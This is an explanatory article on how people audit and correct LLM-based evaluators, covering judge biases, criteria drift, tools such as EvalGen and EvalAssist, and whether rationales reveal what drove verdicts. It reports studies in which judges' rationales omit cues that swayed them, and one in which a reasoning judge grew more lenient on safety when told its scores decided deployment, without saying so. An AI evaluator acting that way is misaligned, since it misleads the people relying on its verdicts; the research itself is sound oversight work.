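# Human auditing and correction of LLM-based automated evaluators

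## What an automated evaluator gets wrong and what a reviewer can do about it

An LLM evaluator, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model prompted to grade text, usually another language model's output. Developers use these evaluators to score models on benchmarks, filter training data, supply rewards during training and look for harmful outputs, mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. The evaluators make mistakes, so developers also ask people to check them. Whether a person can find and correct a mistake depends a good deal on the kind of mistake and on what the person is shown.

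### What goes in and what comes out

*Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates EvalAssist, IBM's open-source tool for building LLM evaluators, with the example of a news company that wants to flag slanted sentences in published articles. An engineer writes a criterion consisting of a question ("Is the text biased?"), two options ("Biased" and "Non-biased") and a short description of each option. The tool combines the criterion, the sentence and any context the task needs into a grader prompt, the full instruction to the model. The model returns one of the two options as its verdict, usually with a rationale of a few lines explaining the choice. Practitioners call this method direct assessment.

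In pairwise comparison, the evaluator receives two outputs and picks the better one, so the criterion needs no list of options. The news company might submit two rewrites of a sentence and ask which is less biased. EvalAssist handles more than two outputs by comparing every pair and ranking the outputs by how often each wins, so four rewrites take six comparisons (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025). In either mode, a developer can also supply a reference answer, which makes the task closer to matching than judging.

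The explanation a reviewer sees may differ from the reasoning that led to the verdict. In EvalAssist, the model writes an open-ended assessment, then picks an option with that assessment in its context. A separate prompt condenses the assessment into the explanation the user reads. Some newer evaluators, known as decision models, return a probability for each option and no explanation.

### Slips, biases and badly worded criteria

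Suppose the evaluator returns "Non-biased" for a sentence that the engineer considers slanted. The engineer can't tell from that label alone whether the model misread this one sentence, has a general tendency that affects many sentences, or applied a faulty criterion exactly as written.

A slip is a misreading of one output, and a reviewer can correct it by changing that verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives several examples from recent models. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, failed an answer that described the relevant filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation. Another judge passed a table row because it had the market, the study period and the main conclusion, but overlooked other fields that the rubric required.

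Running the evaluator again corrects only mistakes that vary by chance from run to run, and there are not many of those. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent the same prompts twice to five LLM judges of 2026, which repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on a set of general user questions. Asking a different model also helps less than one would hope. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) took 84 gradings on which a decision model called Jev was confident and wrong, and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 cases, about twice as many as independent errors would have produced. Pooling the judges' verdicts into a jury did not reliably beat the best single judge either.

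A systematic bias is a tendency to change verdicts in response to something that should not matter. The best-known case is position bias in pairwise comparison, where the judge favors whichever answer comes first, or second. Lukassen and colleagues measured biases of this kind by altering one feature of a prompt and counting how many verdicts changed, then subtracting the share that changed when they merely sent the original prompt again. By this measure position bias has nearly gone from LLM judges: swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 models, against 21 or more for the two older models they tested. Other cues still work. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, padding it, or attaching an invented citation to it all moved verdicts. On questions with a definite answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the better response 97% of the time before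 the changes and 84% after them, averaged over the tests. (Some of that drop may be legitimate. The emotional rewrites could have made the better answer less clear as well as more emotional, and nobody had people re-judge them.)

Correcting verdicts one at a time does little about a bias, because the next batch will have the same problem. A reviewer also cannot detect a bias from a single verdict. To find out whether the news evaluator confuses anger with slant, someone has to run a calm and an angry version of the same sentence. Instructing the evaluator to avoid a bias may not help either. The prompts in this experiment told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but all eight decision models still showed position bias. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities does remove position bias from a decision model. EvalAssist runs a similar swap and flags the verdicts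 that change.

Some LLM judges tend to be too lenient or too severe. On the Russian-language benchmark *RUMBA* (2026), 64% of one judge's consequential errors were grades set too low, while 77% of another's were grades set too high. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked constructed science answers against checklists of claims. The model accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from the answers but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

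The remaining kind of error lies in the criterion. In the news example, the engineer had described "Biased" as considering only one perspective and "Non-biased" as considering several. The tool generated a short text attacking a government policy, which the engineer expected to be labeled "Biased". The evaluator returned "Non-biased", explaining that the text mentioned more than one viewpoint. The text did, so the verdict was right under the criterion as written. But the wording hadn't captured what the engineer meant, since a text can mention both sides and still favor one. When the description of "Biased" was changed to "favoring one side, group, or outcome", the verdict changed. The scenario is invented, but it shows why overriding the verdict would have been the wrong repair, since the flawed wording would have kept misgrading every similar sentence.

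Sometimes people don't agree on the standard that a rubric is meant to express. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three LLM judges graded answers to the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, they agreed on which citation the candidate had left out but disagreed on which grade band the answer belonged in. One examiner read the rubric strictly, two read it generously, and the three models fell in between. Someone has to decide what the rule is before anyone can say which grade was wrong. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the same problem with a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that different political traditions understand differently. People's standards also change as they grade, which is called criteria drift.

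In practice, these errors can be hard to tell apart. Rao and Callison-Burch tentatively suggest that some of the mistakes their judges shared came from rating conventions that the human raters knew but the criteria left out. An apparent bias common to all models might then be a gap in the criteria's wording. Sorting errors by criterion is one easy way to check. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and those lines are the ones to reread first.

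### A worked audit

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) reports a human audit of its automated evaluator. The benchmark asks AI models 2,225 questions about datasets, grouped into 68 long analysis sessions, and each question has a reference answer. The evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether a model's answer matched the reference. To check its verdicts, three people re-graded 450 answers, 150 each. They saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the evaluator's verdict or rationale.

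| Evaluator's verdict | People: answer wrong | People: answer right | Total | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 22 | 207 | 229 | 9.6% |
| "Incorrect" | 212 | 9 | 221 | 4.1% |

The human graders and the evaluator disagreed on 31 of the 450 verdicts (6.9%), and a pass was more than twice as likely to be wrong as a fail. Xu and colleagues describe the sample as 225 verdicts of each kind, though their table adds up to 229 and 221. Using 225 changes the error rates only slightly, to 9.8% for passes and 4.0% for fails. Only one person graded each item, so some of the 31 disagreements could be the human's mistake.

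The sample was half passes and half fails by design, whereas the five models in the benchmark averaged about 41%. If the two error rates hold across the benchmark, the evaluator's mistakes raise the average score by roughly one and a half points. This small effect would matter more if the mistakes fell mostly on one model, and the audit gives no breakdown by model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the five models under test.

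An evaluator can be accurate overall and still distort a comparison between two groups. Suppose the true share of positive cases in a group is p, and the evaluator wrongly marks a share α of the negatives as positive and a share β of the positives as negative. Its estimate of the group's positive rate is then off by b = α(1 − p) − βp. Its estimate of the difference between two groups is off by the difference between their values of b, so the errors cancel only if b is the same in both groups.

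*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows this with an automatic scorer that flagged when models made up facts about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. In an audit of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (a combined measure of precision and recall, with 1 as perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt wording to 33.3% under another. These rates rest on a few dozen responses each, and a test for differences between them was inconclusive. A separate check on 300 matched cases gave stronger evidence. According to the scorer's labels, a more insistent follow-up prompt raised the rate of made-up claims by 9.3 points, but the reference labels put the increase at 2.3 points, which is compatible with no increase. The reference labels came from another language model, so the distortion is relative to that model and not to human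 judgment.

### When review helps

A reviewer who checks verdicts can do harm as well as good, and two rates describe the balance. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of right verdicts that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the evaluator's error rate is e and there are two possible verdicts, a fraction (1 − e) of verdicts start out right and the reviewer leaves (1 − f) of those alone. A fraction e start out wrong and the reviewer repairs d of those. Hence:

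accuracy after review = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·d

As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors but also changes 5% of the correct verdicts to wrong ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the reviewer fixes 50 and spoils 45, so reviewing all 1,000 raises accuracy only from 0.900 to 0.905. If the reviewer instead spoils 6% of the correct verdicts, or 54, accuracy falls to 0.896, which is worse than no review.

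Review raises accuracy only when d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. With a 10% error rate, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. With a 30% error rate, the ratio need only exceed 2.3, and the reviewer described above would raise accuracy from 0.700 to 0.815. So the better the evaluator, the more careful its reviewer has to be. This has probably become a bigger problem over time. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) planted errors in model answers and found that evaluators then missed them more than half the time, so reviewers had many mistakes to correct.

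One way around this is to review only the verdicts most likely to be wrong. In the LongDS-Bench audit, the required ratio is about 9 for passes and 24 for fails, so a reviewer with limited time should read the passes. An evaluator's stated confidence can also help a little. On most of the graded-scale benchmarks that Rao and Callison-Burch used, when a right verdict from Jev was paired with a wrong one, the right verdict had the higher confidence in 57% to 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

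The formula covers only verdict-by-verdict review. A reviewer who rewrites a bad criterion changes all later verdicts, which can help far more than the few corrections that led to the rewrite, or do far more damage if the new criterion is worse.

### Reliance and workload

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For a reviewer who sees a two-way verdict and keeps or changes it, the over-reliance rate is 1 − d, where d is the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer changes, and the under-reliance rate is f, the share of correct verdicts the reviewer changes. The two rates need to be measured separately because a reviewer who approves every verdict of a 90%-accurate evaluator is right 90% of the time and has no under-reliance, but catches none of the evaluator's errors.

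Studies in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice often count over-reliance differently from studies that show the advice first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which excludes anyone who made the same mistake as the AI from the start. Rates from the two designs are therefore not comparable. The order also matters because seeing an answer first tends to pull a person's own judgment toward it (anchoring).

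Reviewing also takes effort. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and a weighted average of the six ratings gives an overall score. Many studies use only part of the questionnaire. Do and colleagues, for example, asked about mental demand, performance and effort on five-point scales. The score records how hard the work felt, and a tool may make reviewing feel easy by encouraging people to accept verdicts without checking them carefully.

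### What a reviewer can look at

A developer can show the reviewer the criteria and the grader prompt, where a careful reader may notice a badly worded definition. The evaluator's rationale can reveal how it interpreted the criterion, as it did for the news engineer. But the rationale doesn't always match the verdict. Doddapaneni and colleagues saw cases in which the evaluator correctly identified a planted error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

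Evidence means the material a person needs to reach a verdict independently, such as the source article or a reference answer. The LongDS-Bench auditors worked from evidence alone. Test cases are example outputs paired with the verdict a person expects. A reviewer who can edit them can look for the evaluator's errors instead of waiting for them to appear. For example, a reviewer could catch a bias toward angry prose by changing one phrase in a sentence and running the evaluator on it again. A borderline case, one that fit neither option clearly, exposed the faulty definition of "Biased".

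## Reading and editing the criteria and the grader prompt

The news engineer in the earlier example had a faulty criterion to repair, but many developers start with only a prompt, a pile of outputs and a vague sense that some of the outputs are bad. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvalGen, a tool that helps such developers write an evaluator and compare it with their own judgment. The paper is best known for finding that the nine practitioners who tried the tool kept changing their criteria as they graded.

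### From a prompt to a set of checks

One task in the paper is writing web-shop descriptions from product details and customer reviews. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt for this task and proposes pass-or-fail criteria in plain language, such as a length limit or a ban on links. The developer rewords these, deletes the ones that don't matter, adds any that are missing, and chooses whether code or a language model should grade outputs on each one.

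GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check for links can be a few lines of Python, but a negative remark about the product is harder to recognize with code, so that check becomes a grader prompt. EvalGen runs each candidate on all the outputs and discards any that crash. Meanwhile, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those grades. A report card then shows how well each check, and the whole set, agrees with the developer. Developers who don't yet know what they want can grade at least five outputs before choosing criteria.

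Giving each output a single thumbs up or down saves effort but loses information. A thumbs up counts as a pass on every criterion, but a thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. A link checker that works correctly therefore loses marks when it passes a link-free description that the developer rejected for being too long. Four of the nine practitioners asked for a way to grade each criterion separately.

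### Coverage and false failure rate

EvalGen fails an output if any check in the set fails it. Two rates describe how well the set does:

- Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that the set fails.
- The false failure rate, FFR, is the share of good outputs that the set fails.

A set that fails everything has perfect coverage and is useless, so Shankar and colleagues combine the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low:

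alignment = 2C(1 − FFR) / (C + 1 − FFR)

On the product task, EvalGen's checks had a coverage of 0.73 and an FFR of 0.39, which gives a score of 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or about 66%. Of the 100 descriptions, 49 were bad, so the checks caught about 36 and missed about 13. They also wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones.

The comparison was with *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, fully automatic system. SPADE works from the history of a developer's prompt. If the developer adds an instruction not to mention the customer's race, earlier outputs probably did mention it, so GPT-4 turns the new instruction into a check. A few edits can yield more than 50 checks, many of them redundant. An optimizer then uses labeled outputs to pick a small set that catches the known failures while keeping the false failure rate within a limit. In tests on nine applications, with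 about 75 labeled examples each, SPADE used 14% fewer checks than simpler selection methods and had a 21% lower false failure rate. LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models, released the part that generates checks, and users have run it on more than 2,000 applications.

The second task in the comparison was extracting facts from transcripts of medical consultations without revealing personal information.

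| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

With human editing, EvalGen produced a shorter list of checks than SPADE on both tasks and had better coverage on one. SPADE included checks nobody had asked for, such as one for a neutral tone in the medical summaries. To detect negative remarks about products, SPADE produced a Python function that searched for phrases like "never order", while EvalGen used a grader prompt.

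This is weak evidence that human editing helps, because the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, and the two systems also select checks differently. SPADE did have one advantage, since it could use every label while EvalGen could use only 16 per task. Neither set of checks should be left unsupervised, since both systems missed two thirds of the bad outputs on the medical task.

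The FFR on the product task is high partly because a single failed check is enough to reject an output. If four checks each wrongly fail 10% of good outputs, independently, the set wrongly fails 34% of them (1 − 0.9⁴). A reviewer who approves each check separately can therefore end up with a set that rejects far too many good outputs. On this task, the researchers had to raise the FFR limit from 10% to 40% before SPADE could find any acceptable set.

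### Nine practitioners and a results table

For the user study, Shankar and colleagues used Twitter to recruit nine people who had built products on language models. The participants had to check GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs for 100 tweets. The model's task was to extract up to three well-known names from each tweet and describe each name in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen and thought aloud while using it. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block.

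The participants were less sure about the finished checks. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well the checks matched their own grades, and gave scores of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6.

The report card was not a conclusive test of the checks, because its figures came from the same grades used to select them. It also relied on few examples, so for someone who had graded eight good outputs, a single false failure would raise the false failure rate (FFR) by 12.5 percentage points. The results table was a better test because it showed how every check had judged all 100 tweets, including those the participant hadn't graded. Everyone liked the table, and one participant said it "earns trust".

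But eight of the nine went down the column for each check, looked for outputs that it had failed, and asked whether the failure was deserved. This finds good outputs that a check wrongly failed, but not bad outputs that every check passed. Only one person read row by row, which can find both. In the LongDS-Bench audit, passes were less reliable than failures, so a reviewer who looked only at failures would have missed the less reliable verdicts.

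### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. The participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked them out by grading. The researchers coined the term "criteria drift" for this.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen. The same five also changed what they meant by existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had a rule that the extracted names must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one exception, but after seeing how often exceptions occurred, they wanted to require only that *most* of the names be proper nouns.

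Drift also affects the grades, and some participants went back and changed theirs. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was. An evaluator tuned to such grades partly reflects a standard its owner no longer holds.

Some drift is an improvement, such as adding a criterion for a newly discovered failure. Relaxing "all" to "most" because the model keeps breaking the rule is more worrying, since the evaluator is meant to catch broken rules. The original rule may have been too strict, but the criterion's final wording doesn't show whether the person learned something about the task or just excused the model's failures.

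It is also unclear whether people's criteria would settle if they had more time. Shankar and colleagues think they might not, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and a new model or prompt brings new outputs. A 40-minute session is too short to distinguish this from ordinary learning that levels off after an hour or two. Later evidence favors some continued change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that people's standards for AI-generated research ideas shifted between two waves of ratings. An idea generator tuned to the first wave may therefore seem to have improved when only the raters' standards have changed.

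As Shankar and colleagues point out, teachers have long revised their rubrics while marking, so criteria drift existed before it was named. The EvalGen study changed how people build evaluation tools, but EvalGen itself handled drift badly, because anyone who thought of a new criterion while grading had to finish the process and start again. Later tools let people revise criteria at any point, and Attune, presented in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives criteria from the outputs instead of requiring them up front.

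### Putting a standard into words

Even people with a settled standard may struggle to write it down. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners as they used EvaluLLM, an earlier tool from the IBM group behind EvalAssist. The participants had to find the best model for writing news headlines by first describing a good headline in an empty text box. One got stuck because the tool required criteria before it had shown him any headlines. Another said it was hard to work out, even in his own mind, what makes a title good. Some typed a step-by-step grading procedure into the box.

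The eight participants wanted templates to start from, results for each criterion instead of a single win rate, and a view of the exact prompt sent to the judge. One participant said the same model's headline always seemed to come first and asked whether the tool ever switched the order. The order matters because of position bias, and no one could have determined it from the criterion alone.

*MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar difficulties in a study of six people, most of them software engineers or doctoral students. Participants had 20 minutes to read 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital intake chatbot and write criteria for the chatbot. They could easily pick out bad replies but found it much harder to explain what was wrong. They also disagreed about what was bad. One wanted the chatbot to skip sympathetic small talk, but two others considered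 it a sign of empathy. Like the EvalGen users, they revised their criteria as they read.

MetricMate, the tool that came out of this study, starts from what people found easy. The user drags outputs into groups, and a language model suggests what distinguishes the groups. The user can then split a broad criterion such as "friendliness" into smaller checks, each shown with examples that pass and fail. This approach seems sensible, but the paper presents only the design and leaves a user study of the finished tool to future work.

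### Direct assessment, pairwise comparison and criteria that fit too closely

The largest of these studies had 15 participants, who all worked at one company and had experience evaluating models. Ashktorab and colleagues asked them to write criteria in EvalAssist for three tasks: judging whether a chatbot's answers were faithful to a company travel policy, judging whether an invitation to an office party was inclusive, and choosing the best summary of a news article. Everyone did each task twice, once with direct assessment and once with pairwise comparison, and stopped when satisfied. The available judges were Mixtral, Llama 3 and Prometheus models, all far weaker than current ones.

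Participants ran the evaluator 0.72 more times per task in direct assessment than in pairwise comparison (p = 0.003). With 131 runs in total, that is about 1.8 runs per task for direct assessment and 1.1 for pairwise comparison, so most people seem to have run the pairwise evaluator once and accepted the result.

The study found no significant difference between direct assessment and pairwise comparison in trust or in workload, which it measured with three questions adapted from the NASA-TLX. With only 15 participants, it could easily have missed a modest difference. Workload differed more clearly by task, and participants rated it about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale for summaries than for policy answers. Seven participants preferred direct assessment, mostly for its clarity and control. Four preferred pairwise comparison, partly because one sentence is easier to write than a rubric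 with options. The other four said their preference depended on the task.

In direct assessment, participants most often refined a criterion by making it more specific (37% of changes). Sometimes they made it too specific. One participant's criterion for a good summary required it to describe the dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and the date, which suits only an article about the auction of a costume from *Gone with the Wind*. Participants had seen only a few outputs for each task, all based on the same source, so they had no examples that showed the criterion was too narrow. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people more varied examples, and Do and colleagues later added generated test cases to the tool. The study did not test the finished criteria on a larger set of articles, so it did not measure how much the narrow wording would reduce accuracy.

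One participant's criterion was that the gift exchange stay within a $40 budget. Others wrote criteria so general ("Which is the best summary?") that the model had to supply the standard. Participants who were equally specific could also want opposite things. Some wanted an inclusive invitation to name every winter holiday, while others wanted it to name none.

Some participants also came to agree with the evaluator by changing the verdict they had expected partway through, often because the evaluator's explanation convinced them. The evaluator may well have been right in some of these cases, and one participant said that it had been more accurate on the participant's own criterion. But agreement rises whether a person corrects the evaluator or defers to it, so a higher agreement rate is not evidence that anyone has corrected an error.

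None of these four user studies measured a detection rate. The EvalGen study recorded comments and a single rating, and the EvaluLLM and MetricMate studies recorded what people said and did in interviews. EvaluLLM could calculate how often a user agreed with the judge, but Pan and colleagues did not report this. Ashktorab and colleagues logged the runs and edits, and otherwise relied on participants' own reports of agreement, trust and effort. The only counts of evaluator errors come from the comparison of EvalGen with SPADE, in which the researchers acted as the users.

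To measure how well people correct an evaluator, researchers need to know beforehand which verdicts are wrong. For *Evalet* (2025), an author picked ten outputs per task that the evaluator had misjudged in one of two known ways. The researchers then ran each participant's rewritten criteria on those outputs three times, which gave 30 chances to get the verdict right.

### Why reading a grader prompt is not enough

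EvalGen's users trusted code more readily than grader prompts, with some reason. Five of the nine participants said that grader prompts were harder to trust because they could not edit them as easily as code. A programmer can read a short function and work out what it will do. One participant was willing to read about ten lines and would judge anything longer by its results. Mistakes in code were also easier to see. Two participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the extracted names, and both got the same check, which looked for the # character. This worked for the one who wanted "#Nike" to become "Nike", but the other didn't want Nike extracted at all. More grading could not fix this, because every candidate check contained the same misreading.

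Seeing the full prompt would probably prevent some mistakes. EvalAssist hid it, and one participant added an instruction to review each summary independently of the others, even in pairwise mode, which compares them. But reading the prompt shows only what the model has been told to do, and the verdicts also depend on how the model responds to the particular wording.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much the wording of the grader prompt matters. They gave 25 LLM judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions meant to be equivalent. For example, a judge might have to answer yes or no to whether a statement is "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other. The researchers also repeated each prompt unchanged and subtracted the changes in answers that occurred anyway, as Lukassen and colleagues did in their bias tests.

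Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 91.6% of the time when the prompt was identical and 73.6% of the time when the wording changed, so rewording changed 18 more ratings in 100 than repetition did. Averaged over the judges with steady enough verdicts to compare, this difference was 18.1 verdicts in 100 for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers accounted for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the differences for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 in 100, the threshold they had set for practical importance.

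Much of the effect on coherence came from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect fell from 18.1 to 7.4 in 100, and most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point. A reviewer who doesn't need five grades may get steadier verdicts with two. The effect also varied by judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6 ratings in 100 on coherence and fewer than 2 in 100 on factual accuracy, while the much older Llama 3 8B lost 33 and 11. The study included no OpenAI models.

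These figures depend on the paired instructions meaning the same thing, which nobody independent of the project has checked. Even researchers who study the wording of grader prompts can overlook a fault in one. The paper replaces an earlier version, withdrawn after review, in which one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers and made every judge look less consistent than it was.

A judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings counts as perfectly stable, so stability doesn't show that a judge is accurate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that more detailed instructions tend to make verdicts more stable. But the criterion about Vivien Leigh's dress was also detailed, and it could give very stable verdicts while failing every good summary of any other article.

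The same prompt can also behave differently when the software around it changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of fifty. When they repeated identical prompts, the model gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when run directly, but only 68.4% of the time through the harness. Changing the model can also change the evaluation, even if the criterion's wording stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that moving to a new version of a judge changed its assessments by different amounts, and in different directions, for proposals and for code reviews. Switching to another family of models was at least as disruptive. In the EvalAssist study, changing the judge was the second most common refinement in direct assessment, at 18%.

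## Whether a written rationale helps people spot a wrong verdict

A rationale is meant to show how the evaluator applied the grader prompt to one output. A reviewer can use it to learn why the evaluator reached its verdict, but only if it gives the real reasons. The reviewer can also check the rationale's claims against the output, which can help them spot a wrong verdict even if the evaluator reached it for other reasons.

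### Reasons written before and after the verdict

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the grader prompt asks for the verdict before the reason, the reason is a justification that cannot have influenced the verdict. If the model writes its reasoning first, the reasoning can influence the verdict but doesn't have to, since the model may favor one option from the start and write reasoning that leads to it.

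Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reports what actually determined the verdict. This is hard to observe directly, so they add an irrelevant cue, such as a label naming the author, and check whether the rationale mentions it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if

P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts)

and the cue leaves the explanation unchanged as well. When a cue changes the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has left out part of the cause.

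### Rationales seldom mention the cue

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with an added sentence, for example one dating it to 1950 or 2025. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72 times when it was labelled as the newer one and 42 times when it was labelled as the older one. Both models explained their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none of their rationales mentioned a label.

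In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, a larger test with six models, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found some exceptions. They used the same kinds of text and added labels for the author's age, education, gender and ethnicity. The table gives some of the more informative results. The shift is the difference in how often the judge picked the first text under the two ways of assigning the labels.

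| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or white | 3 | 46% |

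In the last row, Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the labels barely changed its choices. So a rationale can name a cue that had little effect, as well as omit one that had a large effect.

This criticism of the judges has some limits. The prompt asked for the verdict first and then a brief reason, which leaves little room for a full account. A date can also be relevant to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, though this applies much less to the stories. The models are also old, so the percentages may be different for current evaluators.

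Even when a model reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning may not reveal what influenced it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, judge whether responses were safe. On one set of borderline harmful responses, the share it called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt added that high scores would get the evaluated model deployed. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces from this and two similar prompts found no mention of such consequences, though it could have missed unusual wording.

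Making the judge collect evidence first seems more promising. Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts on five small open models. The first asked which of two summaries was better and why. The second also named four criteria to consider. The third asked for notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then scores based only on those notes, and finally a verdict. The researchers first mislabeled whether a language model or an older extraction program had written each summary, then revealed the correct labels. After the correction, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the first two prompts, compared with 5% to 22% with the third.

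Naming the criteria did not protect against padding. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary, 4% to 11% of verdicts shifted toward the padded summary under the first prompt, 9% to 14% under the second, and at most 2% under the third. However, most of the pairs in their experiments were paraphrases with the same content, so a tie was usually the right verdict. The third prompt produced many ties, and a judge that readily calls ties will look steady whether or not it can recognize a better summary.

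A reviewer who looks for biases by reading rationales will therefore miss many of them, and still needs to change the suspected cue and rerun the evaluator to see whether the verdict changes.

### A claim to check, or a reason to agree

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. Suppose an evaluator fails an answer and gives as its reason that the answer never explicitly calls a filter a mitigation. The reviewer can look for that wording and decide whether the rubric requires it, without knowing how the model reached its verdict. The news engineer found the flaw in the definition of "Biased" in a similar way. A rationale tied to particular passages would be even easier to check.

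Rationales may also help people anticipate a model's other answers, which would help someone decide whether a misreading affects a whole batch. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports some results with GPT-4.1 standing in for the user. Explanations written by GPT-3.5 raised the share of related answers that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly by 11 to 17 percentage points. But most of the gain came from GPT-4.1 attempting more predictions. Its accuracy on the predictions it attempted changed by between −2 and +4 points.

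The case against rationales is that a fluent argument can persuade people of a wrong verdict as easily as a right one. Si, Goyal and colleagues raised this concern in the title of an early fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023).

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found the effect even with common-sense questions, where people hardly need help. They collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes the task fairly similar to reviewing a graded verdict. An argument from GPT-4o in favor of a wrong answer raised its average rating by almost half a point. Oddly, an argument in favor of a right answer lowered its rating by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other, perhaps because people wondered why anyone would argue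 for something obvious. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from nearly two points to about one. (The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other participants.)

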